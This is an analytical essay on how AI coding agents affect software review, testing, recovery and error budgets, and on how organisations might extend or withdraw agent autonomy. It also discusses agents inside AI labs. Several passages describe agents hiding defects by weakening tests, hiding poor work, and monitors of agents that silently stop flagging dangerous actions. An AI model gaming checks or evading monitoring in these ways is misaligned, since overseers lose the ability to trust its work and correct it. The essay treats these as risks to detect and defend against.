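A better test is to give one stage more capacity and measure safe output, the number of changes a service can make each week within its error budget and its repair team's hours. If the booking service doubled its reviewers' hours, they could approve 400 changes a week, but the harm limit would still be 269, so the extra 100 hours would add 69 safe changes. If the service instead cut its recovery time without adding review hours, its safe output would stay at 200, the most its reviewers could approve.

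A single team can rarely run this test using only its failure rate. In Alenezi's simulations, it took about 48 teams and a year of data to have an 89% chance of detecting a four-point rise in the change failure rate. Waiting times are easier to measure because every change contributes to them.

### Two simulated teams

Alenezi built the simulation to study how AI affects DORA's metrics, but it can also be used to compare the strain on review with the strain on recovery. Each simulated team has eight developers who work 40 hours a week for a year. They start a new change as soon as they finish the last one, so they submit more changes when they write faster. Reviewers take changes in order of arrival. After the tests, a scheduled deployment releases everything merged since the previous one. Of the defects that escape, 30% make the deployment fail at once. The rest are latent, and a quarter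 of those later surface and need an unplanned fix.

| | Weaker team | Stronger team |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 2 | 4 |
| Share of remaining defects that tests catch | 55% | 85% |
| Time between deployments | 16 hours | 2 hours |
| Average time to detect a failure | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Basic time to diagnose it | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Share of failures that engineers can roll back | 40% | 80% |

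The stronger team also makes smaller changes. Diagnosis takes 10% longer for each additional change in the failed deployment.

The simulation varies AI-generated code and operational agents separately. Alenezi assumes that developers write AI-generated code 40% faster, but it comes in larger changes, has 35% more defects per line and takes 30% longer to review than human code of the same length. Reviewers are also assumed to be 20% less likely to notice each defect, and failures to take 40% longer to diagnose. At full use in the simulation, operational agents halve the time between deployments, cut diagnosis time by 40%, and write tests that catch 40% of the defects that would otherwise escape. They also replace half of the fix-forwards with rollbacks. When they repair a failed build, however, they hide 15% of the defects that the tests had caught, for example by weakening a test.

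The table gives the results when AI writes 75% of the code, agents work at 75% intensity, or both. The last column gives the approximate hours in failure, calculated as failed deployments times median recovery time. The true totals are probably higher, because a few long recoveries pull the average above the median.

| Team | AI in use | Change failure rate | Failed deployments a week | Median recovery | Hours in failure a week |
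|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 23.5% | 0.85 | 8.9 hours | 7.6 |
| Weaker | Code | 31.4% | 1.64 | 12.9 hours | 21.2 |
| Weaker | Agents | 16.7% | 0.81 | 5.6 hours | 4.5 |
| Weaker | Both | 28.9% | 1.78 | 7.7 hours | 13.7 |
| Stronger | None | 1.8% | 0.31 | 2.3 hours | 0.7 |
| Stronger | Code | 3.2% | 0.63 | 2.8 hours | 1.8 |
| Stronger | Agents | 1.7% | 0.41 | 1.6 hours | 0.7 |
| Stronger | Both | 3.1% | 0.84 | 2.0 hours | 1.7 |

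With both kinds of AI, each team recovers faster than with none, but failed deployments more than double. Hours in failure therefore rise from 7.6 to 13.7 a week in the weaker team and from 0.7 to 1.7 in the stronger. A manager who tracked only recovery time would miss this increase and see an improvement.

Whether the increase matters depends on how many users each failure affects. If every failure affected 10% of users, the stronger team's failures would use 18 minutes of error budget in 30 days without AI and 43 minutes with both kinds of AI, which is the entire budget for a 99.9% target.

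Much of the increase in hours in failure comes from developers starting more changes. Alenezi also ran a version in which AI makes each change faster to write but developers don't start more of them. With both kinds of AI, hours in failure then rise only to 9.2 a week in the weaker team and 1.1 in the stronger.

Agents on their own cut the weaker team's hours in failure by 40%. They barely reduce the stronger team's hours, because it has more failures than before, though shorter ones. The stronger team's tests catch more of the defects, so agents have more chances to hide one.

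Review gives way later than recovery in the weaker team, but more abruptly. With no AI-generated code, the two reviewers are busy 37% of the time and a change waits about seven minutes for review. At 75% AI-generated code, they are busy 81% of the time and the wait is 2.7 hours. When all the code is AI-generated, they can't keep up, and the average wait reaches 72 hours. The median time from commit to deployment is then at least five times the original.

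At the 75% mark, with no agents to help, that median had grown by only 10%, but hours in failure had nearly tripled. If users would accept at most twice the original harm, the weaker team would have reached that limit while its reviewers still had spare time.

Alenezi also tested every combination of the stronger team's advantages to see what each one contributes. With the weaker team's capabilities, AI added 0.9 failed deployments a week. Better tests and smaller changes each reduced that increase by about a third of a failure a week. Adding reviewers made delivery faster but prevented no failures. This last result follows partly from the simulation's assumption that a reviewer with 50 changes waiting reads each one as carefully as a reviewer with none.

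### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody has directly measured any of the AI parameters, so Alenezi repeated the simulation with 600 random combinations of values for them. The ranges included AI that slows developers down and AI-generated code with fewer defects than human code.

| Result | Weaker team | Stronger team |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated code raises the change failure rate | 97.5% of combinations | 97.3% |
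| AI-generated code lengthens recovery | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Agents shorten recovery | 100% | 100% |
| Agents lower the change failure rate | 99.0% | 49.7% |
| AI-generated code shortens the time from commit to deployment | 13.3% | 57.3% |

The 49.7% depends almost entirely on how often agents hide defects they were supposed to repair. Agents lowered the stronger team's failure rate in every combination where they hid fewer than 5% of those defects, but in only 2.5% of combinations where they hid at least 20%.

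These percentages don't measure how likely the results are to hold for real teams, because all 600 combinations share the same simplified process. It has no canary releases or feature flags, which would reduce the harm from each failure. Failures also never compete for the same responder, which makes recovery look better than it would be in practice. Using AI-generated code alone, the weaker team spends 21 hours of a 40-hour week in failure, so real incidents would often overlap and take longer to resolve.

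The simulation is therefore good evidence that recovery can become the problem before review does, but it can't say how often this happens.

### The evidence for review

Of the three, review has the best-documented queue. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 Faros data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, and review took 91% longer. By Little's law, these teams have about 3.8 times as many pull requests in review at once.

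Citing Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, the paper treats review as the bottleneck, so faster coding should not raise output. But these teams merged almost twice as much, which a fixed limit on review would have prevented. Their reviewers either had spare time or gave each change less attention.

The second explanation fits the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of pull requests with a human review fell as the load on reviewers doubled. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. Review can therefore give way without holding up code changes, because people skip it.

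AI-written code takes longer to review properly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. But the effort varies widely. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 pull requests from agents were merged instantly. Others took up maintainers' time, and agents often abandoned them after subjective feedback.

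*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that engineers at Google spend an average of about 60 minutes getting each change they write from review to submission. At that rate, 400 changes a week would take the booking service's engineers 400 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. The ten resulting failures would take its repair team 60 hours. Review and repair would take equal time only if one change in six failed. Measured in working hours, review capacity is therefore likely to run out first at most companies, although agents that answer reviewers' comments themselves would reduce the difference.

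Customer.io, which sells messaging software, added review capacity by letting AI approve pull requests. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes and that the first 500 AI-approved pull requests caused no production incidents. That result is compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 0.6%, well below the booking service's 2.5%, but AI may have approved mainly the easier changes. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) also associates agents' participation with shorter review delays.

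So a shortage of reviewers may not last. Once AI can approve many changes in minutes, the limit moves to whatever comes next.

### Tests, builds and GitHub's outages

Agents run builds and tests far more often than people do, and Develocity, which sells tools for both, says neither has sped up along with coding. According to Fin's *2×*, Intercom ran 2,539 build-and-test jobs and 313 automatic deployments in 24 hours, or about eight jobs per deployment. If each job had a 5% chance of a false failure, as in Alenezi's simulation, about a third of deployments would have at least one false failure.

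Agents may make false failures more common. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used an automated check for signs of flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably. The check flagged agent-written tests about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones, mainly because agents handled random values and files carelessly.

Writing more tests doesn't necessarily help. Bhati cites a trial at Instagram in which 57% of AI-generated test cases passed reliably and only 25% increased test coverage. Testing can therefore fail as a safeguard even when it is fast enough.

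GitHub's experience suggests that a shortage of testing capacity is not the easiest to fix, even though a company can usually rent more build machines. *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026) reports that monthly commits on the platform grew from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion after April. Use of GitHub Actions, which builds and tests customers' changes, grew several-fold during the year.

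In August, three outages disrupted Actions, according to GitHub:

- On August 6, a routine deployment briefly took some servers out of use, and the others were too close to their limits to absorb the traffic. Engineers rolled the deployment back, which confirmed that its contents were harmless but didn't end the outage. A latent bug then kept build machines busy retrying canceled jobs. The disruption lasted almost 11 hours.
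- On August 17, a new peak in traffic overloaded one data center. Programs that automatically repeated their failed requests made it worse, and the outage lasted more than seven hours.
- On August 26, a burst of activity overloaded a database for nearly three hours. Engineers had to limit incoming work by hand because no automatic limit existed.

GitHub installed as much hardware as the power supply in its data centers allowed and moved load to Microsoft's Azure cloud to add capacity. It paused the Azure expansion for about a month after an incident on May 21 made the new environment look unstable.

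The August outages made it harder for customers to recover from their own failures. Neither faster code review nor better rollback would have prevented the outages, which lasted 21 hours in total, or 2.8% of the month. A customer with ten failures a week would expect about one to begin in those hours. If its repairs had to pass through Actions, it might not have been able to deploy them. A shortage of build capacity therefore limits recovery when it stops a team from building a repair.

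### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for a bottleneck after coding. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

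| Measure | Added by autocomplete | Added by interactive agents | Added by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is somewhat unfair, because the autonomous agents in the study couldn't publish releases. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

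Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as review. But review can't explain all of it, because with interactive agents commits roughly doubled while pull requests rose by only 65%, and that difference arose before any reviewer saw the code. Releases in this study are numbered versions of a project, not deployments, so a project that publishes a version every month can put twice as much into each one without releasing more often.

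The study doesn't measure quality directly or track incidents. It shows that something after coding limits output, but not whether recovery is part of it.

Another possible limit is deciding what to build. Develocity quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who considers this the new bottleneck, especially for early-stage projects. Develocity expects it to become the bottleneck for projects in general once verification, review and release keep pace with coding.

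App store data provide some support for Ng's view. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, according to Demirer and colleagues, but total use of newly released apps did not grow. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Developers may be building things that few people want, or users may not be finding the good ones. In either case, faster review and rollback would achieve little.

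### Whether to invest in rollback instead of review

Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, argues that teams should put their next hour of engineering into production safeguards. He works at Rootly, which sells incident-management software. AI is the main author of over 80% of Rootly's pull requests, and AI-assisted review is still the company's bottleneck. He wants gradual releases, better monitoring, and automatic rollback when a change uses too much error budget. He writes that it is too early to say whether this works.

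Rousseau's main reason is that agents often make changes that are correct in themselves but act on the wrong system. At Rootly, an agent was moving feature flags to a new provider and switched the wrong flag in the wrong system, which broke a feature in the test environment for hours. He says no code review would have caught the mistake, because the code was fine.

That is a good argument against relying on code review, but a weaker one for rollback. Restoring an old version of the code would not have reset the flag, and the fault lasted for hours because nobody had noticed it. Rollback also could not undo another agent failure he lists, the extraction of 46.5 million chat messages from a system at McKinsey.

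If review is the bottleneck, better rollback doesn't speed up deployment unless the team also reviews less. Rousseau's proposal therefore amounts to trading some review for better rollback. Suppose the booking service's reviewers catch half of all bad changes, so that 2.5% of changes fail with review and 5% would fail without it. The table shows how many changes a week the service could then make.

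| Arrangement | Review limit | Harm limit | Work limit | Safe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, 30-minute recovery | 200 | 269 | 533 | 200 |
| Twice the reviewer hours | 400 | 269 | 533 | 269 |
| Twice the reviewer hours, 20-minute recovery | 400 | 403 | 533 | 400 |
| No human review, 30-minute recovery | – | 134 | 267 | 134 |
| No human review, ten-minute recovery | – | 403 | 267 | 267 |
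| The same, with the 100 reviewer hours moved to repairs | – | 403 | 600 | 403 |

Dropping review without improving recovery would be worse than doing nothing. If the service cut recovery to ten minutes, its repair team would become the limit, because a quick rollback doesn't shorten the repair work that follows. Rousseau's approach matches careful review only if the former reviewers help with repairs. It would then need 180 hours of work a week for about 400 changes, compared with 280 hours for the arrangement with twice the reviewers. So his argument is reasonable if we consider only reversible failures and the team can recover in ten minutes.

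The comparison changes when some failures do permanent harm. If one in 100 bad changes did, the service would have such a failure every five weeks without review and every ten weeks with it, however fast it could roll back. If the harm is serious enough, no saving in hours justifies the additional failures.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which responders need. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can explain a change on demand, and better than a busy senior engineer would. That may be true, but somebody still has to recognize a wrong explanation. At Honeycomb, an AI reviewer reported a severe fault in a cache, and an engineer dismissed the report at once because he knew the cache stored only directory names. An engineer who no longer reads the code would have a harder time catching such a mistake during an outage.

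Rousseau's best real-world example is Intercom, whose fall in downtime he credits to its production safeguards. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* argues that the AI approvals themselves make Intercom safer. The published figures don't separate the two explanations. AI approved only about 19% of pull requests without a human reviewer, so Intercom's results don't show what would happen without any human review.

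Most teams would do better to review selectively. Bhati recommends matching the checks to the risk, since reading every line limits agents to the speed of their reviewers. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* describes a model that flags a fifth of pull requests and catches 69% of those that need the most work. The model predicts effort rather than danger, but if a similar one predicted danger equally well, the booking service could review 80 of its 400 changes in 40 hours and have 13 failures a week, compared with 20 with no review and 10 with full review.

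### When recovery is the constraint

Recovery limits how fast a team can deploy when changes reach production easily and the service can't tolerate many more failures. This is the situation of teams that let AI approve most changes, or whose reviewers approve them without much thought. Until then, review is usually the tighter limit, as it is at Rootly.

The reliability target matters as much as the speed of approval. If the booking service needed only 99% availability, its harm limit would be about 2,690 changes a week, and it would run out of repair hours long before reaching that limit. At 99.99%, the harm limit would be 27 changes a week, and recovery would limit deployment even with only a few reviewers.

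When changes are small and easy to reverse, and the service has error budget to spare, the limit is more likely to be review, builds or a shortage of good ideas than recovery. Recovery is therefore the limit mainly at organizations that already approve changes quickly, run services people depend on, and can undo most of what goes wrong. More organizations will fit that description as AI takes over approvals, unless their failure rates fall as quickly as their output grows.

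## How fast to extend what agents may do alone

When approvals are fast, waiting for review no longer slows agents down, so an organization has to decide how quickly they may change live systems. It can sort changes into classes with separate limits, because a limit that suits spelling corrections would be too loose for refunds. It can then give agents more autonomy in each class as evidence accumulates, and take it back when failures use too much of the error budget or the responders' time.

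### Sorting the changes

A change's class should depend on how completely engineers can undo it and how many users a fault would reach. The hotel-booking service might sort its 400 weekly changes like this:

| Class | Changes a week | Time to undo | Users exposed at first | What agents may do alone at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages and other text | 150 | Minutes | All | Merge and deploy |
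| Features behind a flag | 200 | Seconds | 5% | Deploy to the canary group |
| Upgrades of shared components | 30 | Minutes to hours | All, unless staged | Open a pull request |
| Database changes | 20 | Hours, and often only in part | All | Open a pull request |

The share of users a bad change reaches can matter more than the number of changes. If 2.5% of changes fail and each recovery takes 30 minutes, the 200 flagged features use 7.5 minutes of error budget a week. The 30 component upgrades would use 22.5 minutes if every bad upgrade reached all users, more than twice the weekly budget of about ten minutes. If a canary release to 5% of users caught the bad upgrades, that would fall to about one minute. The service should therefore build canary releases for upgrades before it lets agents deploy any.

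Agents shouldn't classify their own changes. The service can assign each change a class based on the files it touches and the permissions it needs, choosing the stricter class when two fit. It should also classify a series of related changes as a single change, because otherwise an agent could split a risky migration into small edits that each look harmless.

A low failure rate isn't enough to justify more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of using agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows with agents' abilities. If failures become ten times rarer but each one affects 100 times as many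 users, the expected harm is ten times greater.

### Extending autonomy and taking it back

For each class, the team measures how often changes fail, how many users the failures affect, how long recovery takes and how many hours the follow-up needs. It should also decide beforehand what failure rate agents have to stay below before they may do more alone, because a team under pressure to ship can usually find a reason to discount the last failure.

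Agents then advance one step at a time, from opening pull requests, to releasing to a canary group, to releasing to everyone with automatic rollback. Loosening the rules for all four classes in the same week would make it hard to tell which decision was the mistake if incidents rose. Before a class advances, an engineer should also have practiced undoing one of its changes.

Taking autonomy back should require less evidence than extending it. The booking service could require human approval again in any class that uses up its share of the error budget. It could also slow every class when follow-up fills 75% of the repair team's hours, because the mean wait for follow-up is already 18 hours at that point and climbs steeply from there.

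These triggers shouldn't react to every bad week. The 200 flagged features produce an average of five failures a week, but about 13% of weeks will have eight or more by chance. A trigger set at eight a week would therefore trip about every two months with nothing wrong. A trigger set at 32 in four weeks uses the same rate, but chance alone would trip it in less than 1% of four-week periods. The longer window takes longer to show a real deterioration, so the service also needs a trigger for any single large incident.

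### Google's error budget policy

Thurgood's policy template already works much like this. It freezes most changes, including changes to data, once a service exceeds its error budget for the preceding four weeks. If a single kind of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must put a top-priority item to address it in the next quarter's plan.

The team's work during a freeze depends on what caused the overrun. If its own code or procedures were the cause, it must work on reliability. It may keep developing features if the cause was a company-wide network problem or a service whose own team has already frozen releases. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. Thurgood stresses that the policy isn't a punishment and that halting change is undesirable.

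A freeze ends when enough old failures drop out of the four-week window. Suppose the booking service is normally down for 1.2 minutes a day, which uses about 34 of the 40 minutes it is allowed in four weeks. A bad upgrade then adds 15 minutes, putting the service about nine minutes over budget. If changes cause 70% of its outage time, the freeze cuts new outages to 0.36 minutes a day while 1.2 minutes a day of old outages drop out of the window. The service is back within budget after about ten days. After an outage of more than 40 minutes, it would have to wait the full four weeks.

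Agents could write another 570 changes in those ten days. Releasing them all as soon as the freeze ended would create a large batch, in which faults are hard to find. During a freeze, the service should therefore have agents work on repairs and tests instead of new features.

Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort and suggests alternatives, such as an explicit agreement to shift some of the team's work from features to reliability. If the team sorts changes into classes, it can also withdraw autonomy only from the classes that caused the failures. For example, if a component upgrade used up the budget, agents can go on correcting help pages while people approve the upgrades.

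Agents can't count on the whole budget, because other failures also use it up. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) gives practice scenarios for a service that loses half its budget to background errors.

Nobl9, which sells software for managing reliability targets, proposes in *The Velocity Asymmetry* (2026) that agents read the budget themselves. An agent would release freely while the budget is healthy, defer more decisions as it shrinks, and hand control back to a person when it runs out. The proposal is untested, and one weakness is that latent defects use no budget until they cause harm. At 400 changes a week, an agent could find a full budget while 15 hidden faults are live. The agent must also not be able to edit the target or the measurements. Nobl9 warns that if a target is based only on a service's current performance, that performance will count as acceptable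 whether it is good or bad.

### How slowly a clean record builds

Teams tend to trust an agent after a run of successes, but a short run proves little. If changes fail at a rate p, the chance that n independent changes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 100 clean changes, a failure rate of 3% is still plausible, which is worse than the booking service's current 2.5%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean changes.

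| Clean changes in a row | Upper bound on failure rate | Time at 200 a week | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Half a week | 5 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 1.5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 weeks | 2.9 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.9 years | 29 years |

Agents could therefore earn autonomy over flagged features within weeks, while database changes would take months to reach the same standard.

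Requiring a perfect record also rejects many classes that are safe enough. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, agents have only a 22% chance of making 300 changes without a failure. Allowing up to three failures in 775 changes gives about the same 1% bound and raises the chance of passing to 46%, but it makes the trial longer.

A change counts only once its observation period is over. If the service makes 20 database changes a week and monitors each for three weeks, the latest 60 don't count yet, and reaching 300 clean changes takes 18 weeks instead of 15.

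The record is weaker evidence once the model changes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells developers that this model behaves differently from earlier ones in a few ways. If the booking service switched models every three months, each version would make 260 database changes, but only 200 would complete their observation period before the next switch, so no version would reach 300.

The old model's record still has some value, because the tests, tools and code base stay the same. The service could count each of the old model's changes as a fraction of one by the new model, but it would have to guess the fraction. It would learn more by giving the new model a sample of the work while the old one does the rest, or by having the new model redo past changes whose faults engineers already know.

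The rule also assumes that changes are independent, and agents' changes often aren't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted results across many agents. If one instruction leads agents to make the same edit in ten services, 300 clean edits are closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

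The bound also covers only failures that somebody notices. If monitoring misses half of them, the true bound is twice as high, and it could be higher still if agents hide poor work. The service should therefore have engineers recheck a random sample of changes that seemed to succeed.

Building a clean record takes too long to be much use for actions that nobody can undo. The booking service's refund agents needed an error rate of one in 365,000 to keep paying 1,000 refunds a day. Demonstrating that rate would take about 1.1 million refunds without a mistake, or three years at that pace. Until then, the service has to rely on preventive measures such as low payment limits.

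### Ways to slow agents down

A team that has to slow its agents can choose among several methods, and few of them have much evidence behind them.

| Method | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Finished changes wait, or agents sit idle | Follows from the harm limit, but no trial |
| Senior sign-off | Time of the engineers who handle the hardest incidents | Reported plan at Amazon, which disputes it |
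| Releases only in working hours | Delays, and more changes under observation at once | Spotify's rule, without results so far |
| Smaller changes | More deployments and reviews | DORA's surveys and Alenezi's simulation |
| Recovery drills | Responders' time | Outages in which engineers had no procedure to follow |

A rate limit works better on new tasks than on deployments. If agents write 400 changes a week but the service deploys only 269, the backlog grows by 131 a week. After four weeks, a newly finished change waits about two weeks for release, and by then the code around it has probably changed.

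Senior sign-off on all 400 changes would take 100 hours a week at 15 minutes each. Limiting it to component upgrades and database changes would cut that to 12.5 hours. Automated review may provide some of the same protection using less senior staff time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in a retrospective analysis, Claude's review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If the booking service prevented a third of its failures, its harm limit would rise from 269 changes a week to 403. The net gain would depend on how many harmless changes the reviewer delayed.

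Releasing only during working hours helps if recovery is slower at other times. Suppose the booking service recovers in 20 minutes during working hours and 33 minutes otherwise, which averages 30 minutes if releases are spread evenly across the week. Moving every release into working hours would also raise the harm limit to 403. This works only for faults that appear quickly. It also delays releases, and a change that misses the 5 p.m. cutoff on Friday waits 64 hours.

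Smaller changes have the best evidence behind them, although the surveys show only a correlation. Agents can also split work with less effort than people can. Recovery drills don't slow the agents, and the team can use them to time a rollback before it needs one. The booking service should probably adopt both for every class and keep senior sign-off for changes it can't fully undo. A rate limit is then a backstop for when the budget or the repair team's hours run short.

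### Whether to slow down at all

Software architect Chris Richardson (2026) argues for speed limits on coding agents in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*. An agent can generate code much faster than a team can understand it, so the team ends up running code that nobody understands, which Richardson calls cognitive debt. He objects to treating the agent's speed as a given that people have to keep up with. A team can set its own limit, for example by requiring that one of its members understand each change before it merges.

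Richardson would set the limit separately for each module. He would have agents go slowly in the core domain, the software that makes the business distinctive, and in code that is hard to test or closely tied to other code. They could go faster in code that connects standard components, where tests are quick and mistakes stay contained. He adds that too many changes can overwhelm the deployment pipeline, in which case faster coding leads to fewer successful deployments.

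The consultancy NKD Agility takes the opposite view in *Output Went Up. Stability Went Down*, arguing that AI exposed weaknesses teams already had, such as thin tests and patchy monitoring. It says throttling output returns a team to where it started and wastes what the team spent on AI. It recommends that teams improve their tests, monitoring and recovery instead, and keep their changes small. NKD Agility sells this kind of work, and Richardson sells advice on software architecture. Neither supports their argument with measurements.

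NKD Agility overstates the loss from throttling. The booking service made 200 changes a week before it used agents, so a limit of 269 would still allow about a third more. But the firm is right that a permanent limit would waste the rest of the gain if the service could have improved its recovery.

Better recovery takes time to build, however. Suppose the service needs three months to cut its recovery time from 30 minutes to 20. If it keeps making 400 changes a week during that time, it uses about 64 minutes of error budget every 30 days instead of 43. Slowing to 269 changes a week keeps it at 43 minutes but postpones about 1,700 changes. A restaurant guide might reasonably accept the extra 21 minutes of outage a month, but a hospital's prescription system should postpone the changes. Richardson also wants teams to improve their infrastructure so that they can raise their limits. The two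 sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do until then.

They differ more over how well responders need to understand the code. A responder can roll back code she has never read, which supports NKD Agility's position. But she needs to understand the code to repair it afterward, or to recognize that a refund is wrong when nothing has crashed. If agents became reliable at explaining and repairing code, Richardson's limit would be less restrictive.

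A team can use Richardson's criteria to estimate how likely a change is to fail, and reversibility and exposure to estimate how much harm a failure would do. For example, the booking service's price calculation is core code, but a feature flag can undo a change to it within a minute. The code that sends payments to a bank is a routine connection between systems, but a mistake in it can lose money permanently.

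### Security fixes and the cost of waiting

Slowing down is most dangerous when the delayed change closes a security hole. Microsoft released fixes for 1,413 vulnerabilities on October 13, 2026, according to Kovacs's *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026). The previous monthly record, nearly 1,000 in September, was about ten times the normal number, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The October release alone had more fixes than all of 2020, the previous record year, which had 1,261. The total for 2026 had passed 4,000.

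Microsoft attributes the number of discoveries to language models. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security program, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic writes that the bottleneck in cyber defense has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them fast enough.

Patches can break things too, so corporate security teams often test them before rolling them out, and the larger batches strain those teams further. Some fixes are more urgent than others, and attackers were already exploiting only one of October's flaws. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs on Security that just 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities had appeared in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws so far that year, and that he would patch those first.

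A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a bad patch costs the booking service €10,000 and a successful attack costs €1 million. A week of testing cuts the chance of a bad patch from 2.5% to 1%, which saves €150 on average. Testing is worth the delay only if the chance of a successful attack through that flaw during the week is below 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. The chance could easily be higher than that for a flaw that attackers already use, but probably wouldn't be for an obscure one in an internal tool.

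Google's policy allows for this by exempting security fixes from a freeze. The exemption has less effect when such fixes are rare, but if they grow to a third of a team's changes, a freeze stops only two-thirds of them, and engineers have a reason to label other work as security. The service could instead reserve capacity for patches. If it expects 50 urgent patches a week that fail at its usual rate, agents can make about 219 other changes within the limit of 269.

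Rollback is also riskier for security fixes, because undoing a patch restores the vulnerability, and attackers may by then have learned from the patch how to exploit it. An automatic rollback that suits an ordinary feature could leave the service exposed overnight, so a security fix needs a way to block attacks while engineers repair the patch.

### Agents inside AI labs

AI labs are unusual because their agents change the software that trains, tests and monitors the next generation of agents. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

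Anthropic's models are also improving faster. METR investigated for 11 weeks, with access to internal data, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

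The work behind that progress has probably grown much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must advance two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She estimates that labor is currently sped up perhaps ten times, because the easier ideas run out sooner.

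Ten times the labor may not produce ten times the changes, but a lab that made eight times as many changes at the same failure rate would have to resolve failures eight times as fast to keep the same number open on average. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether METR considered recovery. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

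Some failures at a lab resemble ordinary outages, as when a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little other information. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. This is a single example that the company chose to publish, but it shows an agent shortening recovery in a live incident.

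Recovery metrics would capture that failure well, since crashed jobs are easy to count. Other lab failures would leave the same metrics untouched:

| What agents change | What can go wrong | Would recovery metrics show it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster software | Training jobs crash | Yes, within minutes | Job failure rates |
| Training data filters | Bad documents enter the training data | Rarely | Checks on documents with known answers |
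| Automatic graders | Wrong answers earn rewards | No | People regrading a sample |
| Monitoring of agents | The monitor stops flagging dangerous actions | No, and alerts may fall | Planted dangerous actions |

Even when researchers find one of these faults, undoing it can take a lot of time and computing. A lab saves checkpoints of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. But if a faulty data filter goes in on day 5 and researchers notice on day 45, they lose 40 days of training. On 10,000 chips, that is 9.6 million chip-hours. If the lab has meanwhile used the model to write training data for another model, it may have to repeat that work too. And once a lab has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

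A broken monitor is particularly dangerous when a lab extends autonomy in response to low incident counts, because the agents would seem to be behaving better and the lab would give them more freedom. Changes to monitoring, even small ones, therefore belong in the strictest class. The lab can also test the monitor regularly by planting actions it should flag. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would have to catch 300 independent planted actions in a row before the lab could rule out a miss rate above 1% for actions of that kind.

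A lab can also misjudge its models' capabilities without any system failing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Identifying that possibility took outside reviewers with access to internal data, because rollback times and failure rates would not have revealed it.

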